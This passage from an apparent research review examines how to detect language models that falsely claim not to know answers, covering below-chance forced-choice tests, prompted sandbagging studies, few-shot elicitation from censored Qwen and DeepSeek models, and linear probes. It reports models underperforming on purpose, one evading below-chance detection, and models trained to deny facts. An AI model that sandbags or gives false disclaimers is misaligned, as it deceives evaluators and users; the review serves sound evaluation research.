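The researchers also used a simple probe on Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. They decoded its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, to see which words it favoured at each stage. Offering "Unknown" raised that word's score mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was about three times as large in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions as in the version without that training. This suggests that the abstention forms late and that instruction training strengthens it. But the researchers didn't decode "True" or "False" from the earlier layers, so they can't say that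 the right answer was there before "Unknown" replaced it.

For 94.6–100% of these abstentions, the model's explanation was that the problem was unanswerable. Such explanations may not be reliable evidence of introspection, but this one is a false claim about the problem, which did have an answer, rather than about what the model knew. It also matches the prompt's definition of "Unknown". The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems that really were undetermined, so they weren't choosing it blindly. The errors look more like faulty reasoning than hidden knowledge.

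### Scoring worse than chance

A model can also hide an answer on a forced-choice test by deliberately picking the wrong option. But it can do this reliably only if it has information about which option is right, and over many questions its score will fall below chance.

Psychologists use this principle to detect people who feign an impairment, in a method called symptom validity testing. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, explains that it began as a check on claims of hearing loss and was later used on suspects who say they can't remember a crime. The examiner writes questions about the crime, each with two equally plausible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right.

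Suppose a respondent answers 50 such questions and gets only 15 right. The probability of 15 or fewer by guessing is

$$P(X \le 15) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.5^{50} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. The score is what one would expect from a respondent who knows 20 of the answers, avoids them all, and tosses a coin on the other 30. Anyone who took the opposite of each reply would get 35 out of 50.

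The test depends on the two answers being equally plausible. If the wrong ones sound better, an ignorant person will also score below half. Jelicic describes a case in which ten forensic psychologists who knew nothing about the crime tried the questions first. The examiners dropped 5 of the 25 questions because one answer was more plausible than the other. The suspect, who claimed to have no memory of killing his girlfriend, then got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong. Someone who was guessing would score that badly a little under 6% of the time.

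Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the suspect's amnesia was genuine, but the 6% is the chance that someone with genuine amnesia would score this low. If half of all people who feign amnesia would score this low, and one claimant in ten is feigning, the chance that the suspect's amnesia was genuine is about 50%. There were other grounds for doubting the suspect. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model, because nobody knows how common false disclaimers are.

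### Models with instructions to do badly

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the below-chance test on three small models by instructing them to "deliberately underperform" on ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, which was 10%. The lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B did get worse, but by favouring certain letters rather than by avoiding the right answers. It chose E or F on 58% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose right answer was E. Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when given the more exact instruction to pick the option least likely to be correct, scoring as low as 2.4% and 3.0%.

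The letters Llama chose might have reflected how the questions were built, so Cacioli (2026) reordered the options and reran the test in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% of the questions right when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If Llama had looked only at the letter, it would have been right at E about 50% of the time, so the content of the right answer still influenced its choice. The planned test on individual questions was inconclusive because Llama kept the same letter after the reordering on only 37.3% of them.

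More detailed instructions can make a model more likely to choose the same option regardless of the question. In a third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told two 8-billion-parameter Llama models to work out the right answer and then avoid it. One chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and the other on 87.4%. Both also chose I every time in a control test that gave them the answer format but no question. When told to avoid the right answer, they scored 9.9% and 12.8%, about what guessing would give, though they had got around 40% right under normal instructions.

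A habit of choosing one letter affects what counts as chance. A respondent who always answers D will be right as often as D is the correct answer, which may be less than one time in four. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, work out the lowest score that such habits can produce. Let *p* be the share of questions for which a given letter is correct, and *q* the share on which the respondent chooses it. If the choice has no connection with the right answer, the expected score is

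$$E[\text{score}] = \sum_{c} p_c\, q_c \;\ge\; \min_c p_c$$

D was the rarest correct answer in the set of four-option questions, at 23.7%. Someone who answers without using information about which option is right should therefore score at least 23.7% on average.

Gan and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 of these questions at a stated fraction of their ability. Both normally scored about 97%. When asked for 60%, they still scored over 90%. When asked for 40%, Claude fell to 22.4% and Gemini to 12.8%, and at lower targets each fell as low as 1.2%, or 3 right answers out of 250. A respondent who always chose the letter that was least often correct would score that low less than once in a trillion trillion tries.

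Trick questions can't explain the result, because when six open models answered the full set normally, even the weakest scored 51%. The two models must have used information about the right answers to avoid choosing them. However, the floor is an expected score, so a result slightly below it could be due to chance. Claude's 22.4% was below the floor, but a respondent who always answered D would score that low about a third of the time.

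### Why a normal score clears nobody

A score at or above chance is much less informative than one far below it. GPT-5.6 scored 97% on the questions in the study by Gan and colleagues, but 32% when they told it to answer as a beginner. Its wrong answers were spread across all four letters, and its score was still above the 25% expected from guessing, so a test for below-chance scores would have missed the underperformance.

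Forced-choice tests also miss many people who feign an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that below-chance scores catch 40–60% of feigners in laboratory studies and correctly clear about 95% of genuine cases. Around 45–50% of feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers. Among students asked to feign red-green colour blindness, 73 used this tactic, and the number of right answers on the standard version of the test couldn't separate them from simulated guessers. Many malingerers never score significantly below chance, so *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* has the logic backwards when it calls such a score the *sine qua non* of malingering.

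A score far below chance doesn't prove intent either. Claude and Gemini had been told to do badly, so their scores show that they used what they knew, but not that either model had an aim of its own. A model that had just told a user "I don't know" could get the same score because of a hidden instruction from a developer, or because it misread the task as a request for the wrong answer. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability and chose the less valuable of two sets of coins more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would make ten wrong choices in a row about 0.1% of the time, but someone who thought the task was to find the smaller sum would do it every time. A researcher can check whether a model has misread the task by adding questions that it has already answered openly.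 If it gets those right under the same instructions and still scores far below chance on the questions it said it couldn't answer, it has understood the task.

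## Few-shot examples and the case of censored models

A forced-choice test makes the model answer, but the options usually have to include the right answer. Few-shot prompting avoids this by putting several example questions and their answers before the question the model claimed it couldn't answer, without listing any options for that question. If the model now names Nan Shepherd as the author of *The Living Mountain*, the examples probably made the difference, since the weights haven't changed. Whether the model already knew the name depends on what the examples changed.

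### What examples can change

Few-shot examples can change the format of the reply by showing that a bare name is enough, clarify the task, or make the model more willing to answer, since every earlier question in the prompt is followed by an answer. They can also add information. If the question asks who wrote one of Nan Shepherd's books, an example that gives her as the author of her novel *The Quarry Wood* puts her name in the prompt, and a person who had never heard of either book could then guess it. Of these effects, only added information undermines the inference that the model already had the answer, although a model that is more willing to answer will also guess more.

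*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes prompting Llama 2 7B for the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, 1939. Given the words "Peter Grünberg was born in", the model continued with a city and then the year. After two examples of other people's birth years, it gave 1939 straight away. It did the same when the years in the examples were wrong and when the people were placeholders such as "Author-1", so the examples had changed only the format of its answer.

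The researchers then removed the words "was born in" and listed only names and years, ending with Grünberg's name. After one example, the model wrote 2007. After four correct examples, it wrote 1939, but when three of the four years were wrong, it wrote 2007 again. Without a worded question, the model had to infer the question from the examples, and wrong examples made this harder. The year 1939 didn't appear in any of these prompts, so it must have come from the model. But this is a single fact, and a model could occasionally guess a birth year correctly.

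*Beyond Prediction* (2026) traces through earlier work the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two to different attention heads, the components of a model that carry information between tokens. For judging whether a model falsely claimed not to know something, it matters more where the answer comes from. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang and Lee (2026) prove that a very simple model can learn to use the examples to work out which relation is wanted, such as birthplace, and then look up the fact in a memory stored in its weights. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), the facts are invented and appear only in the prompt, so a right answer is no evidence of what the model knew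 beforehand.

The choice of examples may also affect guessing. *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (2023) compares examples the model fully knows, half knows or doesn't know, and suggests that half-known examples may encourage educated guesses. If so, both right and wrong answers should become more common, which is another reason to report both.

### What the early studies settled

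In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a model that fills in a missing word in a sentence, and found that its answers depended heavily on the wording around the blank. When asked for the city where someone worked, BERT was right 40% of the time if the prompt said "was born in" but 11% of the time if it said "used to work in", because the first wording happened to bring up cities that were common answers in the test. On a new test in which all answers were equally common, its average score over many kinds of fact fell from 30% to 16%.

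Examples helped BERT mainly by showing what type of thing belonged in the blank. If the answer was a city, BERT became more likely to name a city, but the right city's rank among cities rose or fell more or less at random.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 later models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Giving the examples random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by 3–16 points in most comparisons. The models were evidently learning little from how the examples paired questions with answers. But these were classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the results don't carry over directly to recalling an author's name.

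### Controls for added information

The simplest control is to use examples from subjects unrelated to the question. If examples about chemistry and football lead the model to name Nan Shepherd, it can't have learned the answer from them. The examples can still show that the answer should be a short name, which makes a lucky guess more likely, so the researcher has to measure the guess baseline with the same examples in the prompt.

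Another control is to give the examples wrong answers. If the model still gets the test question right, the correctness of the examples didn't matter. If it gets the question wrong, the result is harder to interpret. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) gave models 32 examples with wrong answers. The models got about 30% of the test questions right when they knew the real answers to the examples, and about 41% when they didn't. Wrong answers that contradict what a model knows seem to teach it to answer wrongly, so this control can suppress the knowledge the researcher is looking for.

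The researcher can also run the same prompt on a model that is known to lack the fact. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey, reports that some automatically optimised prompts can "retrieve" facts even from models with random weights, which have not been trained on any text. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, explain that the methods that search for such prompts train on other facts of the same kind, which contain patterns that help predict the test answers. A dozen handwritten examples carry much less information, but if most of their answers are "London", a model with no relevant knowledge will answer "London" more often too. A modern chatbot can guess well, so a model with random weights is too weak a comparison. An older model of similar ability, or the same model asked about events after its training, would be better.

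### Ninety questions for censored models

The largest test of few-shot prompting on withheld facts used models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, chose these models because most earlier work had used models that researchers had trained to lie or keep a secret, which may behave differently. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose weights anyone can download.

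The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong, Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored each reply from 0 for false to 100 for true, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. This favoured questions that Qwen answered falsely over ones that it always refused. The researchers say they preferred questions that drew both true and false answers, since an occasional true answer suggests that the model knows the answer. But a question with five false answers would get the lowest possible score, so the selection doesn't guarantee that Qwen knew the answer to every question.

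To get a list of true answers, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, split the replies into individual claims, and kept those that appeared at least three times and that a second model judged correct. This produced over 1,500 facts. They then drew ten responses to each question from the censored models at temperature 1, and Gemini 3 Flash marked whether each response stated, omitted or contradicted each fact.

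In ordinary use, a single response from Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the facts on average, and 37% of its responses contradicted at least one. The researchers also pooled the ten responses and counted a fact as uncovered if more responses stated it than contradicted it. By that measure, resampling Qwen3-32B without any special technique uncovered 69% of the facts, compared with only 26% for the smaller Qwen model.

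### Sixteen examples, or sixteen turns of chat

For few-shot prompting, the researchers took questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully. They paired these with the censored model's own answers, filtered for accuracy. When they put 16 of these exchanges before each sensitive question, the share of facts that Qwen3-32B uncovered rose from 69% to 86%, and the share of its responses that contradicted a fact fell from 37% to 21%.

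The examples contained none of the censored facts, and the model had written the answers in them itself. But Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty also rose notably when the earlier turns were random chat, and they attribute most of the improvement to filling up the prompt. Perhaps the training that taught the model to censor itself works less well when the sensitive question comes late in a conversation. The random chat result makes it unlikely that the examples worked by demonstrating honesty. It doesn't weaken the evidence that the facts came from the model, since random chat is even less likely to supply them. Honesty was lower with 32 examples than with 16.

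Few-shot prompting worked less well with the smaller Qwen model. It raised the share of facts uncovered from 26% to 50%, but the share of responses containing a falsehood barely changed (45% without it, 48% with it).

The researchers also tried the 16 examples and plain-text completion on three much larger models. Plain-text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a document in which a different, unbiased speaker answers. The table shows the share of facts uncovered in ten responses. The last column is for fine-tuning for honesty, which they tried only on the two smaller models.

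| Model | Ordinary use | 16 examples | Plain-text completion | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 50% | 61% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 92% | 87% | not tried |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 87% | 92% | not tried |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 67% | 81% | not tried |

Repeated questioning drew out only some of what DeepSeek-R1 knew. Across ten ordinary responses, it either never stated about three quarters of the facts or contradicted them more than it stated them. With the few-shot examples, it stated nearly all of them. Its reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, which seemed to make it more willing to answer the sensitive one.

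### Fine-tuning on unrelated honesty

The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations about unrelated subjects in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest, training it to give a frank assessment of that reply. The smaller Qwen model then revealed 73% of the censored facts, up from 26%, and the share it contradicted on balance fell from 44% to 20%. Longer answers alone could explain the increase in revealed facts, but not the fall in contradictions.

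This training can't have taught the models the censored facts, but it is less certain whether its focus on honesty mattered. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, although the honesty data worked better. Training on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't have this benefit. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have shifted the models towards non-Chinese values, or that further training may partly undo the censorship. Fine-tuning changed the models' weights, so the few-shot results are better evidence that the models could have reported the facts.

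### How many of the facts could a model guess?

Casademunt and colleagues argue that the facts must have come from the models' internal knowledge, because none of the techniques used data about the sensitive subjects. This means the techniques didn't teach the models the facts, but a model can also guess a fact correctly, and the study has no baseline for how often that would happen.

Some of the facts would be hard to guess. For example, Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. Others are much easier to guess, such as the fact that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after police used force at a Hong Kong metro station in 2019. A model that knew only that the Chinese authorities suppress dissent could write a similar sentence about many events.

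The printed transcripts show this. One question asks how the relatives and associates of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, were treated after the award. His wife, Liu Xia, spent years under house arrest. With the censorship weakened, Qwen3-32B often described surveillance, harassment and house arrest, but different responses gave his wife's name as Zhang Lili, Wang Jie and Zhao Weigui. The response that gave the name Zhang Lili also described Liu as a posthumous winner of the literature prize. Gemini 3 Flash gave that response an overall honesty score of 15 out of 100, yet credited it with 11 facts and counted only one contradiction.

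The correction for guessing used in forced-choice tests gives a rough idea of how much each model knew beyond generalities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model could get credit for 40% of the facts by making general statements about repression. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 92%, would then have known (0.92 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 87%, of the facts it couldn't get that way. For the smaller Qwen model with 16 examples, the figure would be only about 17%. DeepSeek-R1 almost certainly knew most of the facts, but the smaller model may have known few of them and mostly switched from one general account of China to another.

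To measure the baseline, a researcher could ask about an invented dissident, with the same examples in the prompt, and count how often the model describes house arrest and harassment. Scoring names, dates and places separately from general claims would also help.

### Leading wording

Wu and colleagues point out that "is elected" works better than "has the position of" as a prompt for the office someone holds, perhaps because it rules out posts such as professor. Many of the 90 questions are leading in the same way. For example, a question about which restrictions on Tibetan Buddhism have been reported by human rights groups implies that restrictions exist and that they are the kind such groups object to.

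The questions were the same in every condition, so their wording alone can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 uncovered 26% of the facts in ordinary use and 92% with examples. But the wording could add to the effect by suggesting an answer once the examples have weakened the model's habit of repeating the official account. This matters most for general claims, because a leading question about Li Hongzhi doesn't give away specific details such as the year he left China.

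Techniques that start the model's answer for it are riskier, because the opening words may commit the model to a view. In this study the openings only restated the question, and the gains were modest. Qwen3-32B's share of the facts rose from 69% to 77%, and the smaller model's from 26% to 37%.

### Answers in another persona

Plain-text completion raises a different doubt, because the model is writing lines for another character rather than replying as the assistant that users talk to. It can write convincing lines for a critic of the Chinese government, or for an official, whether or not what they say is true. The set-up also hints that the official answer is not the one wanted.

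The text still comes from the same weights, so a specific, correct date is good evidence that the model stores it. It is less clear whether the assistant could have reported the date. The few-shot results help answer this because the examples leave the model in its usual role. For Qwen3-32B, the examples uncovered 86% of the facts and plain-text completion 85%, so the persona was hardly needed. For Qwen3.5-397B, the examples uncovered only 67% and plain-text completion 81%. The assistant might not have given some of those extra facts under any ordinary prompt. A researcher could test how much the persona makes up by asking it about abuses that never took place.

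### Can the models recognise their own falsehoods?

The researchers also showed each model its own ordinary responses as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Qwen3-32B rejected 81% of its untruthful responses and 8% of its truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects, did only slightly better, rejecting 90% and 6%. The smaller Qwen model rejected 96% of its untruthful responses but also 29% of its truthful ones.

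A model that judges its own answer to be false may know something about the truth, or it may be reacting to the answer's tone. The question also asked about bias and evasion, and many of the false responses are easy to spot because they sound like official statements, declaring that the government "has always been committed" to protecting a particular right. A model could reject these without knowing any facts about Tibet. Rewriting the false statements in the style of an encyclopedia and the true ones in the style of an official would help show whether the model is relying on facts or tone.

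The researchers asked the models, in the same conversation, whether they had just said anything inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B said it had after 78% of its untruthful responses and 27% of its truthful ones. The smaller model said it had after 21% of its untruthful responses and 52% of its truthful ones, so a model's confession is poor evidence on its own that its response was untruthful.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each model on activations from the same true statements, placed after an instruction either to be accurate or to give false information. The average of a probe's accuracy on truthful responses and its accuracy on untruthful ones was 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But on the general questions in TruthfulQA, the probes ranked a false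 answer as more deceptive than a true one only 61% and 53% of the time, respectively, where chance is 50%. The probes may therefore also be responding to the official tone.

### Falsehoods and refusals are not disclaimers

Across the five models, 37–45% of ordinary responses contradicted at least one fact, and 6–20% were refusals. The study doesn't report how many of the refusals were claims of ignorance. Its definition of a refusal covers any reply that declines, changes the subject or gives a general warning without providing information. One printed refusal, from the smaller Qwen model, describes the model as "unable to provide specific information at this time", which could mean that it doesn't know or that it won't say.

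Most of the study is therefore evidence of a related fault, in which a model denies or distorts facts that it is able to state. If training can produce that, it could presumably produce false disclaimers too. But a model may say "I don't know" more often when it really lacks the answer, so the share of disclaimers that hide knowledge could be much lower than the share of these responses that do. To measure how many disclaimers are false, a researcher would have to pick out the replies that claim ignorance, ask those questions again after 16 turns of unrelated chat, and compare the results with those for questions about invented people and events.

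## Linear probes on the model's activations

Resampling, forced choice and few-shot prompting all depend on what the model writes, so they can fail if the model always withholds the answer. A linear probe avoids this problem by using the model's activations instead of its replies. Building one requires access to those activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

### Building a probe

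Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can tell that Nan Shepherd wrote *The Living Mountain*. The researcher starts with a few thousand questions about other books and pairs each with a right answer and a wrong one. The model processes each question and answer as if it had written the answer itself, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each answer typically yields about 4,000 numbers.

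A logistic classifier learns a weight for each of those numbers, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training the probe adjusts only *w* and *b*, so the language model doesn't change.

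A linear probe with 4,000 weights can usually fit 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Fitting the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything in the activations. The researcher has to test it on held-out facts that don't follow from the training facts.

Finally, the researcher gives the model the question about *The Living Mountain* with "Nan Shepherd" as the answer, then with "Muriel Spark" and other names, and compares the probe's scores. The probe can only score a name that someone supplies, so a high score for "Nan Shepherd" is evidence that the model recognises the name, but it doesn't show that the model could recall it unaided.

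The scores also come from a different run of the model. When the model wrote "I don't know", its prompt didn't contain Shepherd's name, so its activations may have contained no information about her.

### Comparing the probe with the model's output

Gekhman and colleagues built probes like this for *Inside-Out*. They compared the probes with the models' output using K, their measure of knowledge, which is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, and the researchers treat a K of 1 as full knowledge of the fact.

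The researchers compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured how strongly the model favoured "correct" over "incorrect".

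The probe had a higher average K than the best of these output scores in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

If a researcher trains a probe on a model's answers marked right or wrong, most right answers will come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to detect unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained each probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model gave to the same question at temperature 2. They didn't test whether this precaution made a difference.

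### The Volvo B58 again

The scores can disagree, as they do for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. For each candidate answer, the table gives the probability that Gemma writes it, Gemma's rating when asked whether it was correct, and the probe's score.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Model's rating | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
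| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction ranked correctly. By the probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of them, so K is 3/8. The model's ratings tie "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a correct ranking. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

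This perfect score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. A random ordering of the six candidates would put the two right ones first one time in 15. A rule that prefers answers containing a word from the question would also get 8 out of 8, because both right answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do. The probe gave every candidate less than a 50% chance of being right, so it would have rejected all six if the researchers had used it to sort answers into right and wrong.

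### Right answers that the model never wrote

Gekhman and colleagues also counted the most extreme cases of hidden knowledge. In these, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, the model had less than a 1% probability of writing the true answer, and the probe still ranked the true answer above every wrong one. On average, 7.2% of the questions met all three conditions. The Volvo question wasn't one of them, since the model occasionally wrote "Volvo".

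These cases make up about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong, which is far too many to be luck. The paper's counts for questions about people's spouses imply more than 200 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would put the true answer first less than 0.5% of the time. The probe also can't just have favoured answers that the model was likely to write, because that would have put the true answer near the bottom.

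The style of the answers could explain some of the result. The right answers used in training matched entries in a database, while the wrong ones came from sampling at temperature 2, which tends to produce odder text. The true answers the researchers added by hand came from the same database. If the probe had learned to give higher scores to names written in the database's style, it would have scored these answers higher whether or not the model knew the facts. To check this, a researcher could add wrong names from the database, such as the right answers to other questions, and see how often the probe ranks one first.

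In these cases, there is evidence that the model stores the fact, but also that ordinary sampling wouldn't produce it. If a model gives no right answers in 1,000 tries, it probably answers that prompt correctly less than 0.3% of the time.

The models in this study mostly gave wrong answers rather than claiming ignorance. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed them to reply "None" but told them to try their best, and "None" would have counted as a wrong answer under the grading rules.

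A poor score from the probe doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The probe's top choice was right on only 32% of all questions, even though the true answer was always among the candidates. If the probe ranked Muriel Spark above Nan Shepherd, that would be weak evidence that the model had never learned who wrote the book.

### Asking the model to judge the answer

A researcher may not need a probe to find out whether a model recognises an answer. For every model and type of fact in *Inside-Out*, asking the model whether a candidate answer was correct gave a higher K than either score based on the probability of writing that answer. This narrows the gap between the probe and the output, and the 40% average is the gap that remains when the comparison includes the model's own rating.

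The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 questions with known answers, while the model had to rate the candidates without any examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from this training rather than from information the model can't express in its output.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where most of the information that seemed hidden was in the model's output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. The conclusion followed in half of them, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe trained on problems with other logical structures scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time.

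The model's next-token scores contained much of the same information. The gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" was wider for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs. The model answered "YES" to everything because "YES" always scored higher, even if only slightly. Requiring a wider gap before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers set this threshold using problems with other logical structures. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 82%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked 98.9% of pairs correctly and the output scores 98.0%, so the probe added little.

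A model could say "I don't know" too often for a similar reason, if its training has raised the score for a disclaimer on every question. The model might then still be able to report the answer if given a few examples in the prompt, without a probe. A researcher should check the model's output probabilities before claiming that a probe has found something the model can't express.

But this explanation doesn't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, because raising every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change their order, and K depends only on the order. The tasks are also very different, since a question about a record label depends on memory and a logic problem doesn't. The probe's advantage on facts may therefore be real, even though Villuri and colleagues found almost none on logic in the larger model.

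### What the probe itself can memorise

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the model's activations contain little useful information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this while studying whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, showed each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and each word kept its tag in every sentence. Since the tags meant nothing, a probe could get them right only by memorising them or by chance.

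They subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe, a small neural network, got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network's high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any set of labels for the words.

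A researcher could adapt this method to authors by labelling each name "correct" or "incorrect" by coin toss and keeping that label wherever the name appears. If the probe gets 85% of the real labels right and 60% of the random ones, its selectivity is 25 points. If it got 80% of the random labels right, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and much of its success might come from memorising names.

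This control doesn't cover everything that matters for a probe of correctness. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words, but that it's less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. "Nan Shepherd" is the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another, so a probe can't succeed just by memorising whether her name is correct. But it can learn that some names are right more often than others. In *Inside-Out*, the filters for overlap between the training and test questions didn't stop the same record label from being a right answer in both, so a probe could do better by favouring the big record labels.

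### Surface cues and plausibility

The wording of an answer can also give clues about whether it's right. *Inside-Out* avoids some of these clues by using short answers and wrong candidates that the model produced itself. Longer answers contain many more of them. For instance, the probes for the censored Qwen models may have responded partly to the tone of official statements.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much a simple clue, whether grading software can read an answer, can contribute to a probe's score. The probe had to choose one of four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. It chose a right one 34 times, while random choice would have averaged 23. But on 34 of the questions, the grading software couldn't read at least one answer, and on 26, avoiding unreadable answers was enough to guarantee a right choice. When all four answers had to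 be readable, the probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions, and a selector that used only surface features did so on 24. That difference is too small to show that the activations helped.

Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text did at least as well as probes on the activations. Such features are less likely to explain their results on logic problems, because some of the wrong conclusions used exactly the same words as the right ones in a different order. The probe still ranked about 90% of these pairs correctly. For factual questions, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that saw only word frequencies and the lengths of the questions and answers, and reports that these features can't explain the probes' results.

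A probe may also be detecting general plausibility, which is harder to rule out. If a model has learned that *The Living Mountain* is about the Cairngorms, its activations may differ between a Scottish writer's name and a Brazilian one's, even if it hasn't learned who wrote the book. The wrong candidates should therefore be other writers who could easily have written it. Villuri and colleagues applied this principle in a maze task. The model read a list of moves on a grid and then judged a proposed final position. Each wrong position was the right one for another list of moves, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct. A probe given only the proposed position did no better than chance.

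The researcher can also measure the guess baseline for the probe by running it on books published after the model's training and counting how often it ranks the true author first among ten plausible names. Suppose it does so for 25% of these new books and for 60% of the older books whose authors the model claimed not to know. If the new authors are as easy to guess as the old ones, the correction used for forced-choice tests suggests that the model stored the author's name for (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 47%, of the older books.

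In *Excess Separability*, a paper on detecting test questions that were in a model's training data, Braun (2026) warns that old and new texts can differ in ways unrelated to memory. Some studies have trained probes to separate texts a model had read from texts published later. But a classifier with no access to the model can often separate the same texts, because they differ in topic and style. The researcher should therefore train the probe only on older books and use the new ones only for the baseline.

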